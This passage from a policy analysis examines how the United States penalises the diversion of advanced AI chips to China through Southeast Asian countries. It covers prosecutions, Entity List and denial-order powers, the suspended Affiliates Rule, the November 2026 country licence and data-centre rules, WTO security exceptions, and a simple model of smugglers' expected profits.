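The United States can act directly against the people and companies that moved the chips, whether or not it finds the partner government negligent. It can prosecute a broker, for example, or cut off a reseller. These measures differ most in how much the United States has to prove. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while officials can blacklist a company because they think it poses a risk.

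### Criminal charges and civil fines

The Export Control Reform Act forbids more than unlicensed shipping. Its *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code bars anyone from buying, storing, financing, transporting or servicing an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. A bank could therefore commit an offence by paying for servers it knows are going illegally to Shenzhen. The Act also covers false statements that reach the government through someone else, so a buyer in Bangkok who misleads an American server maker about the end user may be liable.

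A violation is a crime only if it is wilful. Prosecutors generally must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, so messages such as Zheng's advice to delete references to China are very useful evidence. The maximum penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A convicted defendant also forfeits the goods, the gross proceeds and any property used in the scheme.

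The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil fines after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. It has to show only that a violation more likely than not took place, and doesn't have to prove that it was wilful. The maximum fine is $374,474 as of January 2025, according to the BIS *Penalties* page, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. Gerut reports that in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping equipment worth half that amount, $126 million, to China through a Korean subsidiary.

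After a conviction, Commerce may bar the offender from exporting anything for up to ten years, which can outlast the sentence. It may extend the bar to related people and companies after showing the connection and offering them a hearing.

American export law covers conduct abroad, but a court normally needs the defendant to be present. The Justice Department describes a case about sensitive chips that went to Russia through Bulgaria. Prosecutors charged a Bulgarian employee named Dimitrov in July 2020, but Dimitrov was arrested only in 2022 and extradited in 2024. Dimitrov pleaded guilty in November 2025 and was sentenced to time served after 38 months. Two others, including Dimitrov's father, are still fugitives.

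### Denial orders and the Entity List

BIS can act much faster with a temporary denial order, which its assistant secretary for export enforcement may issue without a prior hearing to prevent an imminent or continuing violation. The order bars the target from any transaction under American export rules and bars everyone else from joining the target in an export transaction. It lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it for another 180 days, or for up to a year if the violations form a pattern.

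Denial orders can halt the operations of a company that depends on American parts. In April 2018 BIS activated one against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE said its main operations had stopped. The order ended in July, after President Trump intervened and ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $400 million in escrow.

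The Entity List, by contrast, restricts what others may send to a company. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. They need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They do not need to show that it broke a law. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications, generally with a presumption of denial, as in the Megaspeed case.

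Like other American export rules, the requirement also applies to sellers abroad. But a listed company keeps the servers it already has.

A listing has no expiry date. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it from the list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that the paperwork takes 15 hours. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In November 2025, for example, BIS removed a Chinese entity after reviewing additional information.

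### The suspended affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered only the named company and any branch that was not legally separate from it. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under another name and keep buying through it until BIS found and listed the subsidiary too. BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule to close this gap. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025).

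The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) adds listed owners' shares together and follows ownership down a chain. Its rule covers a trading firm if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. It also covers a reseller if a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the reseller. An exporter who knows that a customer has a listed owner, but can't find out how large the stake is, must apply for a licence (International Trade Insights, 2025). Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, found that a rule of this kind would immediately cover thousands of additional subsidiaries.

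The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the Treasury secretary announced its suspension in a television interview, according to ArentFox Schiff, another law firm. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

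In the meantime, the older standard applies, under which a legally distinct affiliate escapes the restrictions unless BIS names it (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The owner of a listed reseller can register a new company in a few days, while BIS has to discover the company, gather evidence and take the case to the committee. A subsidiary can therefore buy a great deal before BIS lists it. Kharon found that Haucore, a subsidiary of the listed Chinese server maker Inspur, had bought advanced components from Western companies before BIS listed it by name, and had supplied part of China's nuclear weapons research complex.

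As a partial substitute, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list an address. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added three addresses along with 26 entities in China, Turkey and the UAE. Listing an address covers successive shell companies that share an office, but they can avoid the restriction by moving to another office.

Reviving the Affiliates Rule would help most against companies that re-form after being listed. It would do little against a new front company whose owner is not on any list, such as Hsu's company in Texas, or one that hides its real owner behind a nominee. The rule also exempts companies in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies based there leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast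 Asia.

The suspension matters less than it did for advanced chips going to the five countries under the November 2026 rule, because BIS can examine most buyers' owners before it licenses a shipment. It still matters for ordinary processors, networking equipment and other goods that a listed company's subsidiary can buy without a licence.

### Financial sanctions and prosecution by the partner

The Treasury can block a person, which freezes their assets under American jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with them. It needs an executive order that declares a national emergency and defines who may be sanctioned, and reason to believe that the target fits the definition. It gives no warning, because the target would move the money. The sanctions automatically cover companies that blocked persons own by half or more, an approach BIS copied for the Affiliates Rule. They end when the Treasury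 removes the person from its list, often after a petition, or when the president revokes the order.

Financial sanctions reach further than export controls because most international dollar payments pass through American banks. A reseller who no longer needs Nvidia chips may still need a bank account, and foreign banks often drop a sanctioned customer to protect their own access to dollars. But freezing a firm's assets also hurts landlords, employees and lenders who had nothing to do with the diversion. Asset freezes make the most sense against the people who arrange and finance diversion, as with Khan and nine of his associates in 2009.

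A partner state can arrest people on its own territory, where Washington can't. Its prosecutors have to prove an offence under local law to the local criminal standard, and its courts decide the verdict and sentence. Singapore is using its fraud law in the Aperia case, and Malaysia could prosecute under its permit rules or for a false customs declaration. Taiwan has gone further than either in alleging where the hardware ended up. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China.

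### The companies that sell the chips

Chip makers, server makers and distributors are easier to punish than smugglers because they have offices, assets and reputations in the United States. They are also often the smugglers' victims, as prosecutors allege in the Aperia case.

American law can hold a deceived seller responsible if it ignored warning signs. BIS's rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. They could point to a sudden jump in orders, or to a customer whose data centre is too small for its purchases. A seller that asked sensible questions and received convincing forgeries has a much better defence.

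So far, the large penalties have been for what companies' own staff did. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 over semiconductor technology sent to China. Applied Materials accounts for $252 million of that and Cadence Design Systems for $95 million. Cadence admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university that the United States links to nuclear weapons simulation. Neither case involved a customer reselling an Nvidia server.

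Prosecutors have charged neither Nvidia nor Supermicro over diverted servers, but both face scrutiny from American officials. In April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, sent Supermicro a second subpoena. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that American officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on buyers. On 30 November Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board.

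Private lawsuits could add to the cost of weak checks. Ukrainian civilians injured in Russian attacks have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas, arguing that the companies negligently let components reach Russian weapons. The companies deny making the sales and want the court to dismiss the case. A ruling against them would encourage similar claims over other diverted chips, although connecting an AI server in China to a particular injury would be much harder.

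More liability for sellers makes sense because they see the orders before anyone else does. The Wire China reports that Hsu's shell company bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in China and North Carolina. A seller that had visited the customer might have noticed that it had little actual business. Penalizing sellers for every lie a customer tells could lead them to stop serving small buyers in Southeast Asia. Holding sellers liable only for ignoring warning signs avoids most of that risk, provided BIS explains which checks it considers adequate.

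### Evidence on deterrence

The prosecutions cover a small part of the estimated trade. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) totals four federal cases with 11 defendants at about $974 million. The newest is against a technology company's owner, who was arrested in October 2026 and accused of sending servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The total includes both completed and attempted shipments and, in the Florida case, counts payments instead of goods. Even if all of it had reached China in one year, it would be less than a tenth of the $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues estimate for 2026. EconoTimes counts five cases and 14 defendants.

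Few of these cases have reached sentencing. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*), far below the 20-year maximum. Yi-Chi Shih received a longer sentence, 63 months, in an older case over chips with military uses that went to China (Justice Department, *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison*). Sun's sentencing in the Supermicro case is set for September 2027, more than two years after the shipments that prosecutors trace to China.

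Changes in American policy have complicated the prosecutions. In one of the Houston cases, Judge Kenneth Hoyt demanded internal White House records on President Trump's decision to let vetted Chinese customers buy advanced Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the demand in June, in an order that also delayed the trial. Selling without a licence is still illegal, but a jury may find it harder to see the danger in smuggling an H200 now that the government licenses some H200 sales to China.

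Fines deter some companies and not others. Suppose a trader can sell servers in China for 25 percent more than they cost. A fine of twice their cost outweighs the profit if the chance of having to pay it is greater than one in eight. Epoch AI roughly guesses that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which is above that threshold, but discovery often leads to no fine. An established manufacturer would still worry, because it has other business to lose. A shell company can't pay. Dennis reports that Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor in Houston, described Hsu's company as having "virtually no assets or resources". Only prison or the seizure of the chips and the money is likely to deter the people behind such a company.

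The evidence on listings is also mixed. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, lost much of its supply of advanced chips after BIS listed it in 2019 and tightened the rules on foreign-made chips in 2020. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand, which could then buy American chips again. Pakistan's Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which BIS listed in 2014, was better at hiding its purchases. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 26 Companies to the Entity List* (2024) reports that BIS listed nine more Pakistani entities ten years later as the organisation's front companies and procurement agents. Export Compliance Daily (2024) adds that the organisation had hidden the real users from American exporters and bought goods for an agency that oversees cruise missiles and drones. Its need for disguise shows that listing made buying harder,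 but the buying continued.

BIS is getting more money to find such companies. Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million for work against illegal technology exports and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce. That budget has to cover licensing and every other controlled technology, yet it is smaller than the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors trace to China in the Supermicro case alone. An officer in Taiwan could check servers where companies assemble them, but neither new post is in Southeast Asia, where most of the known diversion routes run.

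### Arguments for and against relying on these penalties

The main argument for penalising firms and individuals is that the penalties mostly affect those responsible. A hospital or university in Kuala Lumpur can keep buying chips while a court tries a smuggler. Partner governments also find these penalties easier to support than a restriction on the whole country. After the Megaspeed listing, Prime Minister Wong said he did not want Singapore to be "used and abused as a conduit", as Bot Mutiny reports. Listings are less precise than prosecutions because they also affect a company's employees and customers, who may have done nothing wrong, but they affect far fewer people than a licence requirement for everyone in Malaysia.

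The most important defendants are often out of reach. EconoTimes reports that Chang, the Supermicro manager, is still at large in Taiwan, although other accounts say he has pleaded not guilty. Buyers in mainland China are even harder to reach. An indictment can still make foreign travel risky, and a partner may prosecute people whom it won't extradite. Listings and denial orders don't require an arrest, but they hurt only people who need American goods or business partners again, and a broker who has already made a fortune may not.

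Intermediaries are also replaceable, as the Pakistani case illustrates, but some are much harder to replace than others. Anyone can register another company like Hao Global, whereas a company that can order $2.5 billion worth of servers needs credit, a plausible data centre and a record that satisfies the manufacturer. Enforcement should therefore concentrate on the large front companies and the people who finance them. Even small cases raise smugglers' costs, though probably not by enough to outweigh the profits on scarce chips.

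A more serious objection is that companies get no hearing before they are listed. A company can lose its suppliers, its landlord and its reputation over a risk that nobody has had to prove. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the statute that courts normally use to review federal agencies. BIS's best answer is that advance notice would give a guilty company time to stock up on chips or move them. That justifies listing a company before a hearing, but not keeping it on the list indefinitely without showing it the evidence.

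A later prosecution can test some of the evidence in court. On 8 December 2026, two weeks after the Megaspeed listing, prosecutors unsealed an indictment over the diversion of Nvidia servers to China. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) identifies the defendant as Shuwei Shao, head of a Chinese electronics company. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports the allegation that Shao was working on Megaspeed's behalf and conspired with other businessmen. A trial might show whether that is true, but it would not necessarily settle whether Apex or the other listed companies pose a risk. BIS could treat these companies more fairly by disclosing the unclassified evidence soon after a listing and reviewing each case within a fixed period, such as the 180-day limit on a temporary denial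 order.

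## Measures against the partner state

BIS can blacklist a front company only after someone has identified it as a front. A licence requirement for a whole country takes effect earlier, because every buyer there has to satisfy BIS before a seller may ship any chips. The requirement also covers hospitals, banks and universities that have never diverted anything. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced such a requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and threatened further measures against governments that let companies evade its new rule.

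The rule took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page text without asking for comments first. The public may comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A partner government that wants changes may therefore have to persuade officials outside Commerce.

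The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two reasons for the rule: chips sent to the five countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere, and Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips have been renting them in other countries. It also cites disinformation, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms, in addition to the military concerns behind its earlier rules.

### A licence for every shipment

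The new requirement covers exports and re-exports to the five countries as well as transfers within them. For example, an assembler in Taiwan needs a licence to send an H200 server to a bank in Jakarta, and the bank needs another to sell the server to a university in the same city. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that related software and technology also need licences, and that some shipments already in transit got a 30-day grace period.

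Companies with a Chinese parent had needed licences since November 2023, even for deliveries to these countries. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Some exporters may have thought the older requirement had also lapsed when Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies had used the confusion to get Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

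The November requirement therefore mainly adds buyers that are neither Chinese nor American. The main objection to the requirement is that most of these buyers are presumably honest. But the front companies in the known cases presented themselves as this sort of buyer. Company-1, for example, allegedly ordered Supermicro's servers as if for its own use. A rule about Chinese parent companies might not have stopped those orders. A licence application would have given BIS a chance to ask where the machines would go, how much electricity the building had and who was paying. Company-1 could have lied on the form, but prosecutors would then have had a false written statement to the government.

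To spare small buyers, BIS could exempt small orders, but a fast procedure for these buyers would be safer. Although a clinic that needs two servers is unlikely to supply computing power to the Chinese army, CNAS identified modest purchases through shell companies as one of the two main smuggling routes, and smugglers would learn from an exemption how much each shell could safely buy. BIS would need enough licensing officers for a fast procedure, and the extra staff in its 2027 budget request have not yet arrived.

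### The exemption for American companies

Sellers don't need a licence under the new country requirement if they report the transaction and the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore keep importing chips while Malaysian, Japanese and German competitors there wait for licences.

A practical argument for exempting subsidiaries of large American cloud companies is that American investigators can subpoena the parent company, fine it and question its staff. A large cloud company also has far more to lose than it could earn by reselling servers, and BIS gets reports on what the exempt companies import.

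American nationality has been a poor sign of honesty in the cases prosecutors have brought so far. Hsu's company was in Texas, and the Florida defendants allegedly used a Tampa company as a front. A smuggler could likewise try using an American shell company that owns a data hall in Malaysia. If the shell had a Chinese parent, the 2023 requirement would still apply, but if its real owner hid behind a nominee, the seller might see only an eligible American buyer. BIS would do better to exempt companies of any nationality that have passed an inspection and agreed to further ones. The large American cloud companies would keep most of the benefit, and the change would answer the complaint that Washington is using a security rule to win them customers.

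### Why these five countries

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in the criminal cases or in press investigations of them. Nanos and colleagues found expensive servers moving to China through Indonesia as well as Malaysia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from public evidence, since none of the main prosecutions involves a route through it. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, or it may expect smugglers to move there. India and Taiwan are not on the list, though C4ADS traced a few shipments through India, and prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that dozens of servers went to China. Differences in volume could justify leaving them off, but a listed government has reason to ask for the figures.

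Indonesia can make the strongest complaint about being put on Washington's list, because it had acted on a US request a few months earlier. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the local Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 because the FBI had asked for an inquiry. They found server racks without the chips, which suggests that nobody had installed them there.

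The requirement would be unfair as a punishment, because Indonesia had done what the United States asked, but it is easier to defend as a precaution. The empty racks are evidence that chips sent to Indonesia may not stay there, and searching a building afterwards doesn't bring them back. However, other governments will notice that the requirement followed a successful raid, and a partner that expects a raid to count against it has less reason to carry one out. BIS could prevent this by publicly separating its estimate of a country's risk from its opinion of the government, and by processing licences faster for governments that help.

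Southeast Asian governments have a weaker complaint about the Gulf, which isn't on the new list even though American officials have long worried about diversion there. Chip exports to the Gulf states have required a licence since October 2023, when the five could still buy chips freely, and the November rule keeps that requirement. For three years, the UAE was therefore treated more strictly than the five. It has since negotiated an arrangement with Washington, which the five lack, but chips going there still generally need a licence.

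Washington's licence requirements for partner states are hardest to defend when compared with its policy towards China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for H200 sales to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A bank in Kuala Lumpur may well ask why it needs permission for a chip that the United States is prepared to sell to China.

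Under the January policy, Chinese buyers can get H200 chips legally, but only with permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security and on strict terms. A manufacturer may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Smuggled H200s escape both the cap and the screening, so diverting them still does damage, but less than in 2024, when no Chinese buyer could get one legally. Diverting the faster Blackwell chips, which the policy doesn't cover, is more serious. A penalty on a partner state should take account of which chips its companies let through.

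### Data centres with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule applies to data centres in every country. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

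BIS has now narrowed the gap by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. It has its own measure of chip speed, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold for a data centre is a total TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.

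Suppose an operator in Johor has 2,000 H100s. It can rent 500 of them to a company in Shanghai without crossing the threshold, but not 800. It also cannot avoid the limit by renting out 400 in Johor and 400 in Indonesia if it runs the two sites as one system, because BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres. A business can run models for its customers or train a small model with 760 chips, but the largest AI models need many times more. The threshold is also far below the 136,000 chips that Nvidia audited at Megaspeed.

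The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre's chips were bought to serve Malaysian customers and it later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator must apply for a licence, even if that owner or operator was not a party to the original purchase. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

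This deadline is hard on operators who relied on what BIS had said since 2009. They may have signed multi-year leases and borrowed against the rent. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of similar earlier arrangements contestable. BIS has a good case for closing the gap, since renting a chip gives a Chinese developer much of what owning it would. But its case for treating past rentals as violations is much weaker, because its own published opinions allowed such computing services.

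BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. So a Chinese retailer can keep using a large data centre abroad for this purpose. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary commerce, but the same chips can also train a language model, and BIS will depend on the data centre's operator to notice if they are used that way.

The data-centre control doesn't mention Malaysia, but Malaysia stands to lose a great deal from it because much of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers. Nvidia let its cloud partners build much of this business. Teoh reports that Nvidia required them to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

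### The warning about evasion

If a country tolerates evasion, BIS says it may impose new licence requirements on advanced chips, downgrade the country's standing in the export control system, or put companies on the Entity List and temporarily forbid exports to them. It also mentions import restrictions, which would affect what the country sells to the United States.

These steps vary widely in severity. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country in a better group can receive some controlled goods without individual licences. Singapore has been in one of the better groups for years, so a downgrade would affect its trade in laboratory equipment and machine tools as well as in chips. The threatened chip licence requirements already apply to the five countries, although BIS could still become stricter about granting licences. Import restrictions would do the most harm to people with no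 part in the diversion, such as workers in a Malaysian furniture factory. Commerce could not impose them under the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with exports, so the president would need another statute.

BIS's summary of the rule gives no test for toleration and no conditions for removing a country from the list. The commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, so the State Department, which has to manage the consequences abroad, need not be involved. BIS can remove a country simply by amending the regulation that names it, but a government seeking removal has to know what would persuade BIS to do so.

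The missing test matters because saying that a state "tolerates" diversion is an accusation, while listing it for risk is not. When BIS revises the rule after the comment period, it could add a test requiring evidence that officials knew about a diversion and let it continue.

### Earlier designs

Congress wrote a clearer test in 2010, in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act. The act borrowed the term "destinations of diversion concern" from the BIS proposal that had alarmed Dubai three years earlier. It required the president to designate a country if its government allowed substantial diversion of sensitive goods to Iran. The president had to weigh much the same factors BIS had proposed, including whether the government was unwilling or unable to stop the diversion.

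Once a country was designated, listed goods required a licence, with a presumption of denial. The president could delay this requirement for twelve months at a time if the country's government was improving its controls, and had to offer American help during the delay. The designation ended when the president certified to Congress that the country had adequately strengthened its system. A government could therefore see how it might get onto the list, how to postpone the penalty and how to get off the list.

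No president designated any country. This may mean that the threat worked, as it apparently had with the UAE in 2007, or that presidents found the penalty too severe to use on a friendly country. The Act's test was also flawed because it put a government that couldn't stop diversion in the same category as one that didn't want to. Even so, it would be a better starting point for AI chips than the November warning.

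The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, sorted countries into three fixed tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were in the top tier, and their companies could buy chips almost without limit. The arms-embargoed countries and Macau were in the bottom tier and could expect refusal. Everyone else, from Singapore and the UAE to Poland and Switzerland, was in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over three years, or about 50,000 H100s, not counting small orders and sales to specially approved companies.

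A middle-tier government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to give access to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States, so they faced limits in Malaysia that they do not face under the November rule.

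Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (JD Supra, 2025), but Commerce abandoned it just before that date, after protests from industry and allies. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it, along with its control on model weights. Placing a country in a tier did not accuse it of diversion, and governments knew in advance what they could buy and how to get more. But the quotas limited honest countries as much as careless ones. A Swiss laboratory faced a ceiling because of its government's diplomatic standing, regardless of the laboratory's own record with chips. The November rule is better targeted but gives governments less notice of what Washington expects.

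In July 2025, between these two rules, Bloomberg reported that Commerce had drafted licence requirements for AI chips going to just two countries, Malaysia and Thailand. The draft would have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping there without licences for some months. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement for American AI chips about ten days after the report, and Commerce never issued the draft.

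Malaysia, like Dubai in 2007, tightened its law soon after a threat that Washington didn't carry out. The permits gave customs officers the legal basis for their seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport, but they did not keep Malaysia off the list in 2026. Malaysian officials may reasonably conclude that passing a law delays listing by about sixteen months, although Washington could reply that most of the suspected trade continued anyway.

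### The first effects

On 26 November 2026, a week after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Dell, Supermicro and others told buyers about the halt, and it was unclear whether it would be temporary. Brazil was not among the countries named.

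Sellers may still ship to exempt American companies and to anyone with a licence, so the rule does not require a complete halt. But Nvidia had good reason to be cautious. Its chief executive had just resigned over the Megaspeed affair, and a mistaken shipment could bring a large fine. Buyers also seem to have had trouble finding out what to do. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the *Financial Times* report, mentions halted bank lending and a cloud executive who said there was no guidance on how to apply. If that is right, BIS could have avoided part of the early damage by publishing instructions along with the rule.

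In Malaysia, financial trouble began before the rule took effect. Banking executives had told Teoh by 13 November that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One said that once the United States investigates a company, "no lender will touch you". YTL Power, the parent of one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value that week, about 5.5 billion ringgit ($1.3 billion), as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed.

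These figures reflect the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls, so they can't be counted as effects of the licence requirement, which BIS announced on 16 November. They do show how exposed Malaysia is. Approved data-centre investment rose from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Even if BIS hasn't refused a licence, uncertainty about when the chips will arrive is enough to make a banker hold off on a loan and delay the project, including one with no Chinese customers.

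None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly defied the rule. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), citing a joint statement, reports that Singapore's ministries were studying the details and talking to American officials and affected companies. Indonesia asked its data-centre industry how the rule would affect it. On 18 November Malaysia told data centres to comply with the American requirements. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, went furthest, telling CNBC that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending these goods to China and would examine companies more closely, "especially data centers", according to Ang.

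Such promises are easy to make in the first week, and it will take months to see whether inspections follow. But their tone differs from Malaysia's on 10 November, when its trade minister said there was no credible evidence to investigate. Listing these countries got their governments' attention in a way that two years of inquiries into individual companies had not. The Megaspeed scandal broke at the same time, so we can't attribute all of that attention to the rule.

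### What world trade rules allow

The United States and all five countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main treaty on goods generally bars members from restricting exports except through duties and taxes. It also requires them to apply the same export rules to all members. Requiring a discretionary licence for chips going to Malaysia, but not for chips going to most other countries, conflicts with both obligations unless an exception applies.

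The United States would rely on the security exception in article XXI of the treaty. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action concerns trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken during war or some "other emergency in international relations".

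The United States has long maintained that each country alone decides when the exception applies. WTO panels, which judge disputes at first instance, disagree. In 2019 a panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory ruled that panels may check whether an emergency exists and whether the measures have a plausible connection to it. It found for Russia. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence twice, over steel and aluminium tariffs and over a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a label saying "China". In the Hong Kong case the panel accepted that relations were tense but did not consider them bad enough to be an emergency.

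By that standard, the United States would probably do better to defend its chip licences as a limit on military supplies. BIS has justified the controls on military grounds since 2022, and the treaty's word "indirectly" could cover a server that reaches a Chinese weapons laboratory through Malaysia. The argument is less convincing for a server that runs a shopping site. Import restrictions would be even harder to justify. Blocking Malaysian furniture, for example, doesn't keep any goods from an army, so the United States would have to show an emergency and explain how the furniture was connected to it.

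A partner that won a WTO case against American measures would gain little. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear a case since December 2019, and a losing government can block a panel's report by appealing to it, as the United States did with both rulings of 2022. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls have since expanded. Even with a final ruling, a partner could only retaliate against American trade, which a country that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips would be reluctant to do. Singapore also has a free trade agreement with the United States, but that agreement has its own security exception.

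## Choosing between individual and state penalties

World trade law is unlikely to stop the United States from restricting a partner, so the choice between penalising traders and penalising their government depends mainly on how traders and governments would respond. A smuggler weighs the profit on a sale against the loss if caught, while a government weighs the cost of policing its traders against the penalty it might avoid. Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows when either threat can work, and two episodes, one from the Cold War and one from the war in Ukraine, provide a rough check.

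### What a smuggler and a government stand to lose

Suppose a smuggler buys AI servers for $60 million and sells them in China for $75 million, gaining $15 million. If the authorities later prove the sale, the smuggler loses $60 million in fines and confiscated property. If the probability of getting caught is *p*, the smuggler's expected profit in millions of dollars is 15 − 60*p*, which is negative only if *p* is above 25 percent. A smuggler who cares only about money will go ahead if the probability is lower than that.

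Suppose the smuggler works through a shell company that never holds more than $5 million. A court can take no more than that, so the smuggler finishes $10 million ahead even if detection is certain, and a fine ten times as large would not change this. Prison would make a difference, but only if the police can arrest the smuggler.

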